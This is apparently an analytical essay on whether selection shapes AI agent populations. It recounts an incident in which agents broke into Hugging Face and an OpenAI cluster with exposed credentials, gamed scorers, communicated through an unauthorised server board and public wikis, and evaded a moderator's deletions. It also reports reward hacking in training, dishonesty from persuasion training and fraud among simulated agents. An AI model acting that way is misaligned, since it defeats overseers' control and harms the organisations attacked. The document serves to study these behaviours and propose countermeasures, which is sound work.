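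About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and by the next afternoon agents were running their own commands on the company's servers. Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped early on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. On 19 July agents gained administrator control of a research cluster at OpenAI. An alert that day finally led OpenAI to stop the tests, and it disclosed its role on 21 July.

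Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the main board. Their agreement with the company excluded the events in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. They could not run the main model. They left most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and warn that these agents made mistakes. For studying selection, the most serious gap is training, because the only account of what training rewarded comes from the developer.

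### What the training rewarded

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in an essay on the incident that training reinforced the use of the server as a message board and a route to the internet, because both helped the model score higher. OpenAI confirms only that in "rare cases" during the training of some models, including the one that drove the attack, agents learned to use improvised channels and training then reinforced this. OpenAI thinks this probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the agents in July. It gives no figure for how much reward the agents gained from using the Artifactory board itself.

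OpenAI started training a new "highly persistent" model on 11 June, according to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison. Patel's essay instead describes the persistent model as already in training when the board began in May. If the model in Willison's timeline was behind the attack, other models had started the board, and this one was trained while the board existed.

OpenAI also reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat during the run, but serious forms, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. If training had rewarded messaging in general, the overall rate should have risen too. It more likely rewarded the messages that brought an agent something useful. OpenAI believes the habit began with legitimate training, in which models learn to work with subagents through an official tool,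 and that the models then applied what they had learned to tasks where they had no such tool.

The evidence that training rewarded cheating is stronger. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a positive reward, which reinforced the behaviour. Another had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, which its interface did not allow, so it took control of the machine and changed the time. Training rewarded that kind of behaviour too. OpenAI found that unauthorised probing of its infrastructure became more common as a training run progressed.

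The behavioral selection model predicts that a faulty score would work this way. OpenAI attributes broken training tasks to unstable infrastructure and small misconfigurations, which are hard to eliminate at such a scale. A sole developer would face the same problem and could also repeat OpenAI's monitoring mistake. OpenAI already had software that scans a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. According to OpenAI, the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

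### What later agents took over from earlier ones

Patel describes three "civilizations" of agents, each growing out of the remains of the one before. The link between the May board and the July board is the weakest part of that account. OpenAI had wiped the May board, so the July agents could not read it. The agent that started the main July board seems to have arrived at the idea by experiment. About seven hours after discovering that it could create folders on the server, it began using them to ask for help. It didn't know that other agents had opened a smaller board a few hours earlier. Its training may have made the idea more likely to occur to it. But an agent in May had the same idea with no earlier board to copy, so the return of the practice within a day of the restart is only weak evidence of inheritance. It is better evidence that deleting a shared record does little to stop a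 practice that agents can easily reinvent.

Inheritance is much easier to trace on the July board itself. About ten hours after the board opened, the founding agent passed its notes to a newcomer with the same problem and a much larger budget. While active, the newcomer sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents, nine of which had at some point received work that led back to the newcomer.

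Conventions also spread among the agents. On 9 July an agent created a folder to serve as its personal mailbox, but it went unused. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first attempt, created its own mailbox and asked its peers to reply there, which they did. Several hours after that, a third agent looked at a similar mailbox, decided to adopt the convention and made one that eventually held 124 entries. Conventions on the board varied, agents copied them, and some spread more than others, so it is reasonable to say that selection acted on them. As with the cheats that Vaid planted, the agents were the environment in which the conventions spread. Chance may also have mattered, since the mailbox that failed was much like the one that caught on.

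The best example of inheritance comes from 19 July. Agents based on a different model, with different later training, found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the server and used them to regain administrator rights. Patel attributes the whole takeover of OpenAI's cluster to this newer model. OpenAI describes two runs that day and explicitly attributes only one to the newer model. Even on OpenAI's narrower account, the later agents benefited from what the earlier ones had stored, although the two groups had different weights.

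### Message boards on public wikis

In September, researchers reported that other agents, also thought to be OpenAI's, had been using public websites in the same way. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, summarises the findings of Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues about DSEWiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers. The agents apparently had time-limited research tasks, and they left answers on the wiki for one another. They made about 13,000 edits in the week after 16 June. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports that the agents gave themselves 3,700 distinct names over six weeks. Volunteers soon found more sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Researchers told Fortune (2026) that they believed these agents were separate from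 the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

A human moderator was deleting the agents' pages in alphabetical order. On 19 June the agents noticed this and began making backup copies with names that started with ZZZ. Alphabetical deletion reaches these pages last, so the moderator was unintentionally favouring the pages that were hardest to get rid of. If the pages had been named at random, selection alone would gradually have produced the same result. This is mostly a case of planning, though, because the agents worked out the pattern and acted on it the same day.

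Messages on the July board at OpenAI also began with "zz". Wijk and colleagues attribute this to the tool that agents normally used to read the server, which listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so the prefix put messages at the top. The board's users need not have learned the habit from the wiki, because two groups of agents that face similar problems can develop similar habits, as unrelated animals can evolve similar bodies.

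It is still unclear how so many agents found the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that reinforcement learning may have stored the wiki's name in the model's weights, so that later agents had it from the start. That would be a case of inheritance, but OpenAI had not confirmed it when Willison wrote.

### Whether any variant left more copies

Selection requires inheritance, but it also requires that some variants leave more copies because of what they do, and there is hardly any sign of that in the July incident. OpenAI decided how many agents to start and when, and there is no evidence that it started more of a particular kind because of what earlier ones had done on the board. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the internal research model and 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol, but those shares don't show which model left more copies. The agents' efforts to fool the scorer also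 didn't raise their scores.

On 11 July, participation in the attack rose within hours from about 20 per cent of the agents on the board to more than 90 per cent. To apply the Price equation to the 533 agents that were already there, one can count each as leaving a single copy, namely itself. Every agent then has the same fitness, so the covariance term, which measures selection, is zero. The whole increase belongs to the second term, which covers changes in the agents' own behaviour, in this case joining a promising attack after reading about it.

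Patel quotes Hugging Face's finding that the agents had built a "self-respawning fleet" across eleven of its machines. OpenAI's description suggests that the agents were spreading software that let them control the servers, rather than copying the model. An OpenAI researcher also told Patel that the cluster the agents took over at OpenAI was separate from the clusters with access to model weights.

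A more likely route to reproduction is an ordinary development decision. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and collaborative, and it had already made other models from it. If OpenAI chose this model as a parent because its persistence got results, the descendants could have inherited a tendency to break rules along with the persistence. OpenAI has not explained why it made those models or said whether they behaved in the same way. On 25 July, more than two months after the first message, it stopped training and running the research model and everything derived from it. This was the only clear act of selection in the case, and it selected against the misbehaving lineage.

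### Why the agents helped one another

These agents mostly cooperated. If selection had made them selfish, one would expect them to hoard discoveries and exploit each other's work. Wijk and colleagues found instead that agents freely shared discoveries that had no clear benefit for their own tasks. Explicit trades made up a very small part of the traffic, and the investigators noticed no free-riding. Some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances but might reveal to the others how the scorer worked. One received permission to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Another tried a risky experiment and never reported back, and its peers warned everyone not to repeat it.

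There was some friction among the agents, but none of it amounts to agents trying to get ahead at their peers' expense. Agents overwrote each other's work, and one complained that another's programs were blocking its queue and that requests to pause had been useless. The agent that first proposed one of the risky experiments prepared to run it on itself, estimated the danger to its own score, and backed out. A few agents refused to join the attack because they judged it unethical.

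One reason is that they had little to compete over. ExploitGym scores each agent against a fixed standard, so an agent lost nothing when another passed, and a general way to get around the scorer would have helped them all. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour detected an interest in the scorer in 97, but a wish to help peers or the group in only 21. If OpenAI had announced that it would keep only the top tenth of the agents, they might have behaved very differently.

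Many of the volunteers also believed they had little to lose, because they had already seen a calculated flag and assumed the scorer would disqualify them for it. One that still had a very large budget reasoned that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". Patel responds that some agents clearly thought they were making a sacrifice, and quotes one whose "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget. But the same agent reasoned that its earlier error had lowered the value of its own run. Agents that believed they had already failed had little reason to protect their own runs, but that doesn't explain why they chose to help their peers when they could have stopped or reported the problem. Wijk and colleagues found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

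Shared weights offer another possible explanation. Biologists use a rule named after William Hamilton to predict when selection will favour sacrifice among relatives:

$$\rho B > C$$

Here $B$ is the number of offspring the recipient gains, $C$ is the number the helper loses, and $\rho$ is how closely the two are related. Identical copies have $\rho = 1$, so selection should favour any sacrifice where the others gain more than the helper loses. An instance that gives up its own run to save hundreds of copies would be like a skin cell that dies to protect the body, and its sacrifice would still benefit the weights they share. But Hamilton's rule explains behaviour that built up over many generations in which helpful relatives left more descendants, and nothing suggests that these agents had such a history. Shared weights may still have helped by making it easier for agents to understand each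 other's very terse messages. They can't be essential to cooperation, since agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol used the same board.

Shared training is the explanation that best fits the evidence. OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate, and its agents often treated messages from strangers as instructions. One hesitated because the attack on Hugging Face was unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Another, which had promised to take part in a risky experiment, reasoned, "We should obey collective." This looks more like obedience to the wrong authority than loyalty to kin. Wijk and colleagues heard a similar suggestion from an OpenAI researcher but did not have the scope to investigate it. A proper test would compare models with and without collaborative training. It would also compare agents that think they have failed with agents that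 think they can still pass.

We can therefore learn little from the incident about whether selection breeds selfish agents, because these agents did not go through generations of selection. We can learn more about whether misbehaving agents will get in each other's way or report each other, as a sole developer might hope. Hundreds of these agents cooperated in an attack that many of them recognised as out of bounds, which was probably worse for the people in charge than selfishness would have been.

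### How much purpose to read into the agents

Some readers objected to Patel's language, arguing that programs do not form civilizations or have desires. Patel replied that no one can make sense of the behaviour without words like "intention" and "collaboration". Patel thinks the real question is whether smarter models, whatever one calls them, could manipulate the training of their successors.

Patel is right that some of these words are useful. "The agents were trying to find out how the scorer worked" summarizes the transcripts well and helps predict what the agents did next. The grander words add claims that need their own evidence. "Civilization" suggests a continuity that the wiped board lacked. "Sacrifice" suggests a heavy loss, but a volunteer gave up only a test score and the rest of a run that was going to end anyway. On the German wiki, agents used the word "swarm" in only three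 posts. Wijk and colleagues also warn that the AI agents that did their reading may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the others were. Both companies found evidence of the break-ins in their own systems, so the break-ins are not in doubt.

The case for selection does not depend on this dispute. On the evidence so far, practices passed from earlier agents to later ones through stored text, and training rewarded ways of getting round graders. Resource acquisition was common, with 66 of the 100 agents in the automated analysis showing an interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. Oversight evasion was common too, but agents aimed it at automatic scorers and security checks far more often than at people. There is no evidence that either trait led OpenAI to make more copies of the agents that had it. There is also little sign of rivalry between copies, so faulty rewards,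 impossible tasks and a shared place to write explain the incident better than a struggle for survival among the agents does.

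## Judging automated firms and internal markets under one owner

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had little to compete over, because their test scored each one against a fixed standard. A developer can create competition without any outside rival by dividing compute among teams of agents according to their results. Teams can then gain at one another's expense, and those with the best results grow.

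Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) imagines a company in which AI agents do all the work, including the managing. Patel gave this picture only a 25 per cent chance of being roughly right. The essay's main claim is that AIs have collective advantages over people because they are digital and can be copied, merged and scaled. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why the best corporations don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen's answer is that corporations consist of people, who can't be copied. Because an automated firm consists of files, its owner can copy a gifted engineer, a manager, or a whole team whose members work well together. In Patel's example, copies of an AI version of Google's chief executive replace all 30,000 of the company's middle managers.

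The owner still has to decide which teams deserve more copies. Patel mentions that the leadership could simulate different one-year plans and choose the best, or run "some kind of evolutionary process on different departments", giving more money and compute to those that perform well. The second option turns departments into a population under selection, and the speed of selection depends on how often the owner revises budgets. A habit with a 5 per cent advantage could take over half of a population copied every night in about three months, but would need over 23 years if the owner revised budgets only once a quarter.

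Patel also takes from Branwen the idea that a company's internal planning needs an outside measure of success to correct it, and that profit and loss provide one. This check is weaker for a sole developer. Customers can buy less, but they can't go to a competitor, so a division can raise its profit by charging more for worse work. Company profits would then be a poor measure of whether the divisions that grew were well run.

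### Why copies might not need to compete

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Wei Dai (2019), a writer on AI risk, gave a reason to expect very little internal rivalry. Human companies stop growing at some size because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Much of this cost arises because people want different things. Employees hide information from their bosses, managers spend effort on looking good, and the company pays auditors to watch them. If every worker were a copy of one AI that faithfully served the chief executive, almost all of these costs would disappear. Judging by output alone, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AI should not run the entire economy.

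On this view, an internal market would waste effort. *Your left brain doesn't trade with your right* similarly argues that an AI that masters a new field could share the relevant weights as easily as copying a file. A commenter on that post asks whether this will still hold once AIs keep learning on the job, since copies that learn separately may stop being interchangeable.

Dai's argument is sound for copies that have the same goal, but identical weights don't guarantee that they do. A developer that tells one instance to maximise its battery division's profit and another to maximise its software division's profit has given the same model two conflicting goals. Selection can also work against the company when no unit has a selfish goal, if the owner judges and funds the units separately.

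Suppose ten automated firms under one owner each earn 10. One of them starts passing on half-finished work, which saves it 2 and costs the other nine a total of 3. It reports 12, the others report about 9.7 each, and the company's total falls from 100 to 99. An owner that copies the best-performing firm will copy this one. If all ten firms end up passing on half-finished work, each earns 9, and the company has lost a tenth of its income. The result is the same whether the first firm's managers were cheating or had misjudged when their work was finished.

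An owner that looked only at the total would never reward the habit. But the total doesn't show which of the ten units is worth copying, and a developer with thousands of units will want to know. Separate accounts show this, and they also bring back some of the rivalry that Dai's argument leaves out. Unlike a firm in a real market, the owner chose this rivalry and can end it without going out of business.

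### When machines build machines

The danger is greater if a division's output includes copies of itself. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, model an economy in which AI helps make AI. Each firm runs one machine. Humans decide how much electricity the machine gets, and its software allocates the output. Software of type $h$ first builds $h$ new machines, installs a copy of itself on each, and then turns the remaining output into goods for people.

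Suppose a machine can produce 1.5 units in a round. Efficient software has $h = 1$, so it replaces itself once and leaves 0.5 for people. Software with $h = 1.1$ leaves 0.4 for people, and its lineage grows by 10 per cent a round. A small copying error is enough to start such a lineage.

Whether profit-seeking stops machines from building too many copies of themselves depends on what buyers can see. If buyers know exactly which software each machine runs, the price of machines that copy too much can fall so low that firms would lose money by giving them enough electricity to spread. Ely and Szentes prove that efficient production can last in this case. If all machines look alike, they all get the same amount of electricity, and those that copy too much multiply. The only stable outcome is then an economy in which machines make only more machines and people consume nothing.

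The authors find the same outcome when buyers can see nearly everything. In this version, buyers get a reading of how many machines each machine built, with a random error of at most $a$ in either direction. Efficient machines can produce any reading up to $1+a$, and nearly all machines are efficient, so buyers pay the full price for all of these readings. Assume the harshest treatment for higher readings, in which buyers destroy every copy that the machine made. If $G(x)$ is the probability that the error is no greater than $x$, software of type $h$ still leaves an average of

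$$h \, G(1+a-h)$$

copies. This equals 1 for efficient software. A slightly higher $h$ adds copies in proportion, but it hardly raises the chance of an impossible reading, because the model assumes that errors close to the limit are extremely rare. Slight over-copiers therefore always gain ground, however small $a$ is.

In a numerical example, the effect is slow. Suppose errors become steadily less common as their size increases from zero to a limit of 0.1. Software that builds 1.01 machines is then detected in 0.5 per cent of rounds and leaves about 1.005 copies per round on average. At that rate, it would take about 930 rounds to grow from 1 per cent of the machines to half.

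A sole owner can also be stricter than buyers in a market. If it scraps the copies of every machine with a reading above 1.09, it wrongly scraps 0.5 per cent of the efficient machines' copies, which it can replace from a saved file. Efficient software therefore leaves 0.995 copies on average. Software that builds 1.01 machines now exceeds the limit 2 per cent of the time and leaves 0.990, so its share shrinks. A single buyer has no reason to refuse a machine with a reading of 1.095, which is almost certainly a good one, but the owner does because it bears the whole loss if over-copiers spread.

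The table separates the results that need many firms from those that one owner could reproduce among its divisions.

| Result in the model | What produces it | Under one owner |
|---|---|---|
| Visible over-copiers stay rare | Low prices lead firms to cut their electricity | The owner can cut the electricity without any prices |
| Hidden over-copiers spread | All machines get the same electricity and copy their own software | Carries over if the owner funds divisions that it can't tell apart |
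| Slight over-copiers spread despite good monitoring | Buyers accept any reading that an efficient machine could produce | Carries over if the owner is equally lenient |
| Human consumption falls to zero | Firms take prices as given, and none is responsible for the total | Avoidable, since the owner can see the total fall and shut machines down |

Over-copiers grow because machines put their own software on the machines they build, not because firms compete. An automated research division that trains its own successors, or that sets up new teams from its own prompts and memories, would be in a similar position. If the developer instead loads every new machine from a master file, $h$ is no longer heritable, so over-copiers cannot spread.

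### Early programs with internal economies

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat met a simple version of this problem with Eurisko, a program he built around 1980. It was a collection of heuristics, or rules of thumb, that could discover new heuristics. Each had a numerical worth, and the program used the more valuable ones more often. It also recorded the creator of each concept. At first every entry read "Lenat", according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*, but as the program ran, more and more entries named the heuristic responsible.

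One new heuristic in Lenat's program Eurisko quickly reached almost the highest possible worth. Lenat found that it added its own name to the list of creators whenever another rule made a valuable discovery. An article on LessWrong compares such heuristics to viruses. Eurisko had one owner and ran on a personal computer in Lenat's office, so outside rivalry didn't cause this. Any rule that could write in the records could give itself credit it hadn't earned. Lenat caught the problem because he read the results each morning and removed the mistakes, which one person can't do for thousands of agents.

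Eric Baum's Hayek system, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, made credit scarce. Its simple agents worked together to solve block-stacking puzzles, holding an auction before each move. The winner paid its bid to the previous winner, made its move, and then received the next winner's bid. *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* describes a later version in which an agent could have offspring once its wealth passed a set level. Parents gave their offspring some starting money and received a share of their later profits. Earlier versions also charged a small tax and removed agents that ran out of money.

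These rules left little room for free-riding. An agent that bought control for 20 and improved the position might sell it for 25. An agent that did nothing could expect no profit from the sale, and the tax would slowly bankrupt it. Because agents could not create money, the trick that worked in Eurisko would have earned nothing. Baum (1999) reported in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* that Hayek solved harder block puzzles than any earlier learning program.

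Property rights and conserved money protect the agents from one another, but they don't protect the owner. In Hayek, agents earned rewards by solving puzzles. If they could earn rewards by fooling a scorer, they would bid more for positions that made the scorer easy to fool, and the payments would reward every agent that had helped set up the deception.

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a modern version of this market that runs on language models. Its agents share a single frozen model but have different prompts, separate wealth and fixed bids. As in Hayek, the highest bidder acts and pays the agent that acted before it. Each agent also pays rent between tasks. The system replaces bankrupt agents with amended versions and makes mutated copies of the richest. The population meets all of Lewontin's conditions, with prompts as the inherited material, and has a single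 owner.

The results show why an owner might want such a market despite Dai's argument. On a set of mathematics problems, agents restricted to short outputs went from 15.9 to 57.0 per cent correct in the best run, but the average run reached only 43.9 per cent. A single unrestricted agent using the same model scored 51.9 per cent, so the market didn't reliably beat it on this task. On questions about company finances, the market averaged 52.5 per cent, against 45.0 for the single agent.

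On the finance questions, the average fell only to 48.0 per cent without the auctions, but to 26.0 per cent when the system stopped creating new variants from failed agents. The turnover of prompts apparently mattered more than the bidding. Qi and colleagues also added a generalist agent that could use every tool, to see whether it would take over. It multiplied for a while and then shrank back to a single agent, while the specialists kept growing, so broad access to tools gave no lasting advantage in this market. The researchers judged agents by their results on the tasks, so it is unclear whether the richest ones also misled their buyers.

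### Training models to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) examined what happens to honesty when models are trained on the behaviour that wins approval. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated people, all played by another language model, each commented on both versions and picked one. The first training method taught the model to imitate the version that most of them preferred. The second also taught it to predict their comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

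The trained models usually became more persuasive and less honest. With the second method, the simulated audience preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the original's 55.9 per cent of the time, and the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent. In one case the trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. The audience preferred the trained Qwen's social media posts 57.5 per cent of the time, while the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent. Human participants also chose the trained Llama's product descriptions over the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

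El and Zou measured five kinds of misconduct in the two models, and misconduct increased in nine of the ten combinations. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more popular while disinformation fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent. With the first method, Qwen's sales pitches became no more successful (50.1 per cent), but misrepresentation still rose from about 9 pitches in 1,000 to about 14. Some of the change may therefore be a side effect of the training rather than a result of audiences rewarding dishonesty.

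El and Zou's experiment contains no rival companies, although they present their findings as a warning about competitive markets. The two competing versions came from the same model, and one developer could run the same training on its own sales division. A monopolist has less need to win customers, but it may still want them to buy more, approve of its plans or vote for politicians it likes. If it trains its agents on whether people say yes, the lack of competitors will not keep the agents honest. The effects were mostly small in absolute terms, though, and the models tested are far weaker than current ones.

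### Ten agents in a town

In *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), the company Emergence AI tested what happens when agents have to support themselves. It ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. The agents had jobs, permanent memories and more than 120 tools that let them send messages, vote, and punch or rob one another. The rules forbade violence, theft, arson, deception and hoarding. Agents had to keep earning energy or die, and the town as a whole had no goal. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used all four.

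| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all dead in about 4 days) |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within 7 days) |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |

The crime figures come from Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, which explains that the GPT-5-mini agents died because they failed to do what survival required. The Grok and Gemini towns each had roughly 46 crimes a day for as long as they lasted. All the towns had the same rules and scarcity, so the choice of model made far more difference than the pressure to survive. Each set of figures comes from one run, though repeated runs gave broadly similar outcomes. The models were cheap versions that their makers have since replaced.

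The town without crime is the most relevant to Dai's argument. All ten of its agents ran on identical weights, but each had its own account of credits. Akkil and colleagues checked what the agents told one another against the account records and confirmed 18 frauds, the most in any town. Typically, an agent that still had credits announced that it had none left and would soon shut down, and asked others to send it one. The Grok town had 4 such frauds in the four days or so it lasted, a similar daily rate, but the Gemini town had only 3 in the full 15 days.

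Identical copies therefore deceive one another over money when each has to keep itself running, so shared weights alone don't prevent deception. This doesn't refute Dai, who assumed that the copies all serve one person, whereas these agents had different jobs and served nobody. A developer that gave each automated firm its own budget, and closed those that ran out of money, would create some of the same conditions.

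Agents also behaved differently depending on which other agents were in their town. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6 per cent of their actions in their own town but 0.4 per cent in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues also report that Claude agents committed no crimes among themselves but began to commit some in the mixed town. They committed three crimes there in 8,168 actions, which is very little evidence of a trend.

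The towns tested survival pressure without inheritance, so none of this was selection in the full sense. Agents could die, but no town produced a new one. The residents of the mixed town approved a proposal to create an eleventh agent, called Lux, and wrote it a welcome letter, but it never appeared. When an agent died, its habits were lost unless others had already picked them up, and agents that succeeded at fraud were not copied.

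One small experiment did include offspring. Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, put 16 agents, all based on the now outdated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a grid where they gathered food, traded and fought. The agents attacked one another 76 times in a game where they could only try to survive, but made no attacks and had three offspring in a game where they could also reproduce. Inheritance therefore needn't make agents more aggressive. But each result comes from a single game, and the second was shorter and used a smaller grid. The offspring inherited attributes such as strength and speed, while the same unchanged model made every agent's decisions, so a strategy of attacking or cheating could not have spread through inheritance. To test whether such a strategy would spread, Emergence AI could start a second town from the memories and prompts of the first town's richest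 residents and check whether the false pleas for credits became more common.

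## Choosing measures that stop or weaken the selection

If Emergence AI started its second town from the agents' original files instead, it would get rid of the false pleas for credits but also lose everything useful that the residents had learned. Most measures against selection involve this trade-off. Completely removing inheritance, variation or unequal copying would stop selection, but developers rely on all three to improve their agents.

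### Restarting from a reference copy

A developer can stop inheritance by periodically clearing its agents' memories and restarting all of them from a vetted reference copy. Vaccine factories follow a similar rule. The tuberculosis vaccine BCG consists of live bacteria, which mutate as factories regrow them. Asadian, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2023) report in *The effect of in vitro consecutive passages and culture medium* that the World Health Organization recommends making no vaccine from a culture more than 12 passages (transfers to fresh medium) away from the freeze-dried master stock. The researchers deliberately exceeded this limit, regrowing one stock up to 34 times over a year, and found 19 genetic variants. Five of these were in every sample, including the earliest, and some may be sequencing errors. The bacteria's growth rate and visible characteristics had not changed, so a factory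 that checked only those would have missed the variants.

Suppose that 1 per cent of a developer's agents have a habit with a 5 per cent copying advantage, and the developer restores the population to its reference state every 20 rounds. Just before each reset, the ratio of agents with the habit to agents without it is

$$1.05^{20} \times \frac{1}{99} \approx 0.027$$

so the habit's share never passes about 2.6 per cent. Without resets, it would reach half of the population after about 94 rounds. The developer has to choose an interval that suits the fastest-spreading habit, which it may not know about. A habit with a 20 per cent advantage would reach 28 per cent before each reset, and keeping it below 2.6 per cent would take a reset every five rounds.

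The limit also depends on each reset restoring the same state. The table shows the habit's share just before each reset in four cases.

| What the developer does at each reset | Round 20 | Round 40 | Round 60 | Round 80 | Round 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restores the original reference | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Saves the current population as the new reference | 2.6% | 6.6% | 15.9% | 33.4% | 57.0% |
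| Builds a new reference from the best performers | 2.6% | 12.5% | 43.0% | 80.0% | 95.5% |
| Restores the original reference but keeps stored memories | 2.6% | 5.9% | 9.7% | 14.1% | 18.7% |

Saving the current population has the same effect as never resetting. Choosing the best performers is worse, because it adds a round of selection at each reset. The figures assume that agents with the habit are twice as likely as the others to be chosen. In the last case, half of the agents that had the habit before a reset relearn it from old notes. The share of agents with the habit eventually cycles between about 23 per cent just after a reset and 44 per cent just before the next.

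A developer can detect both failures by measuring how common the habit is just after each reset. It should be equally common every time, and a rise means something has carried over from before the reset. This test won't catch a habit that agents reinvent later in each cycle, as OpenAI's agents did when they rebuilt their message board within a day of the restart.

Starting from a clean copy also doesn't protect against selection if the run is too long. Rugbjerg, Myling-Petersen and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse genetic error modes constrain large-scale bio-based production*, studied bacteria engineered to make mevalonic acid, an ingredient of medicines and fragrances. Making the chemical slowed the cells' growth by about 30 per cent. Filling a 200-cubic-metre industrial tank from a small frozen sample takes 60 to 80 generations, so the researchers grew five cultures from one clone for about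 that long. Production began to fall after 34 generations and was undetectable by about the seventieth, because mutants that had stopped making the chemical had taken over. This happened among bacteria with a single owner, without competition from a rival manufacturer. The researchers first estimated that only about one producing cell in 40 million turned into a non-producer per generation.

How much a reset loses depends on how much the AI agents have learned since the last one. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, all the improvement came from inherited changes to code, so restoring the first agent would have erased it. A developer can keep some of the gains by having staff review what the agents learned and add the best of it to the reference. If 10,000 agents each write five notes a day for 20 days, they produce a million notes. A reviewer who reads 500 a day would need 2,000 working days to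 read them all. Reading only the most-used 1 per cent would take 20 days, but selection has already favoured those notes, so reviewers would have to judge them on their content and ignore their popularity.

### Running a few approved versions

A developer can reduce variation by allowing only a few approved combinations of model, prompt and tools. If every agent is the same, selection has no variation to act on. The developer can enforce this with little effort by comparing each agent's files with the approved ones, and any mismatch would show that the measure was failing. The BCG experiment is a good reason to compare files rather than performance, since variants that perform alike may still differ. The comparison doesn't cover what an agent reads while working, so a shared memory can bring variation back even if all the files match.

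The main drawback is slower improvement. In *Economy of Minds*, accuracy on the finance questions roughly halved without new variants. Useful prompts had to be found while that market was running, so a developer that already had good ones would probably lose less. Uniformity can also be a weakness. *Multicellularity in animals* (Howe, Rink and colleagues, 2022) reports that genetically diverse insect colonies can divide their work more efficiently and resist parasites better. Similarly, if all 10,000 agents are identical, a message that misleads one will probably mislead the rest.

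When a developer restricts variation among its agents, a flaw in an approved version affects every agent from the first day. Such a flaw may be easier to notice than one that spreads through selection, because a habit that all agents share shows up in the first few examined. Restricting variation therefore makes sense mainly for developers that examine new versions thoroughly before approving them.

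### Copying by quota or lottery

If scores don't affect copying, a habit can't spread by raising scores. A developer could give each approved line of agents a fixed quota of copies and compute, or draw lots to decide which agents to copy. Under a lottery, traits can still spread by luck, a risk that fixed quotas remove. In the standard model of random drift, a habit that starts in 1 per cent of 10,000 agents has a 1 per cent chance of eventually taking over, and this would typically take about 20,000 rounds, or 55 years at one round a night.

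A lottery, however, copies poor agents as often as excellent ones. A developer could compromise by allotting a fifth of the copies by score and the rest by lot, which cuts a 5 per cent advantage to about 1 per cent. The habit would then need about 460 rounds to reach half of the population. But useful skills would also spread five times more slowly, because the lottery weakens selection for good and bad traits alike. The delay is worthwhile only if the developer uses it to find out why the high scorers do well.

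Another compromise is to hold the lottery only among agents that pass a minimum standard. This is a sensible way to remove broken agents, but it can bring selection back. If 95 per cent of the agents that skip safety checks meet the standard, compared with 90 per cent of the others, the agents that skip checks will still leave 5.6 per cent more copies per agent on average. A lottery also fails if each running instance gets a ticket, because an agent that starts extra subagents gets extra tickets. The developer should assign quotas to whole lines of agents and count subagents towards them. If the covariance term of the Price equation stays above zero for some habit round after round, the lottery isn't working.

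Some biologists do the opposite and make copying depend more tightly on what the owner wants. Rugbjerg and Olsson (2020), in *The future of self-selecting and stable fermentations*, describe bacteria with sensors that let cells grow only if they make the product. In an earlier experiment, Rugbjerg's group tied a gene that the cells needed to the genes for making mevalonic acid, so cells that stopped making the acid should have died. Production became only slightly more stable, because some mutations shut it down with less harm to the essential gene. A developer that rewards its agents more precisely should expect similar loopholes.

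It may be safest to use scores only to inform people. Staff would study the best agents, work out which methods made them good and write those methods into the reference copy, but agents that scored well would not be copied more than the rest. This is slower than automatic copying and requires staff who can tell a good method from a trick.

### How bodies limit selection among their cells

A human body contains tens of trillions of cells that descend from one cell and share almost all their genes. Mutations make some of them divide faster than they should, and these cells gain at the body's expense. Biologists analyse this as selection at two levels, among the cells within a body and among whole bodies. If inheritance is faithful, the Price equation splits accordingly:

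$$\bar w \, \Delta \bar z = \operatorname{Cov}(W, Z) + \operatorname{E}\left[\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{within}}(w, z)\right]$$

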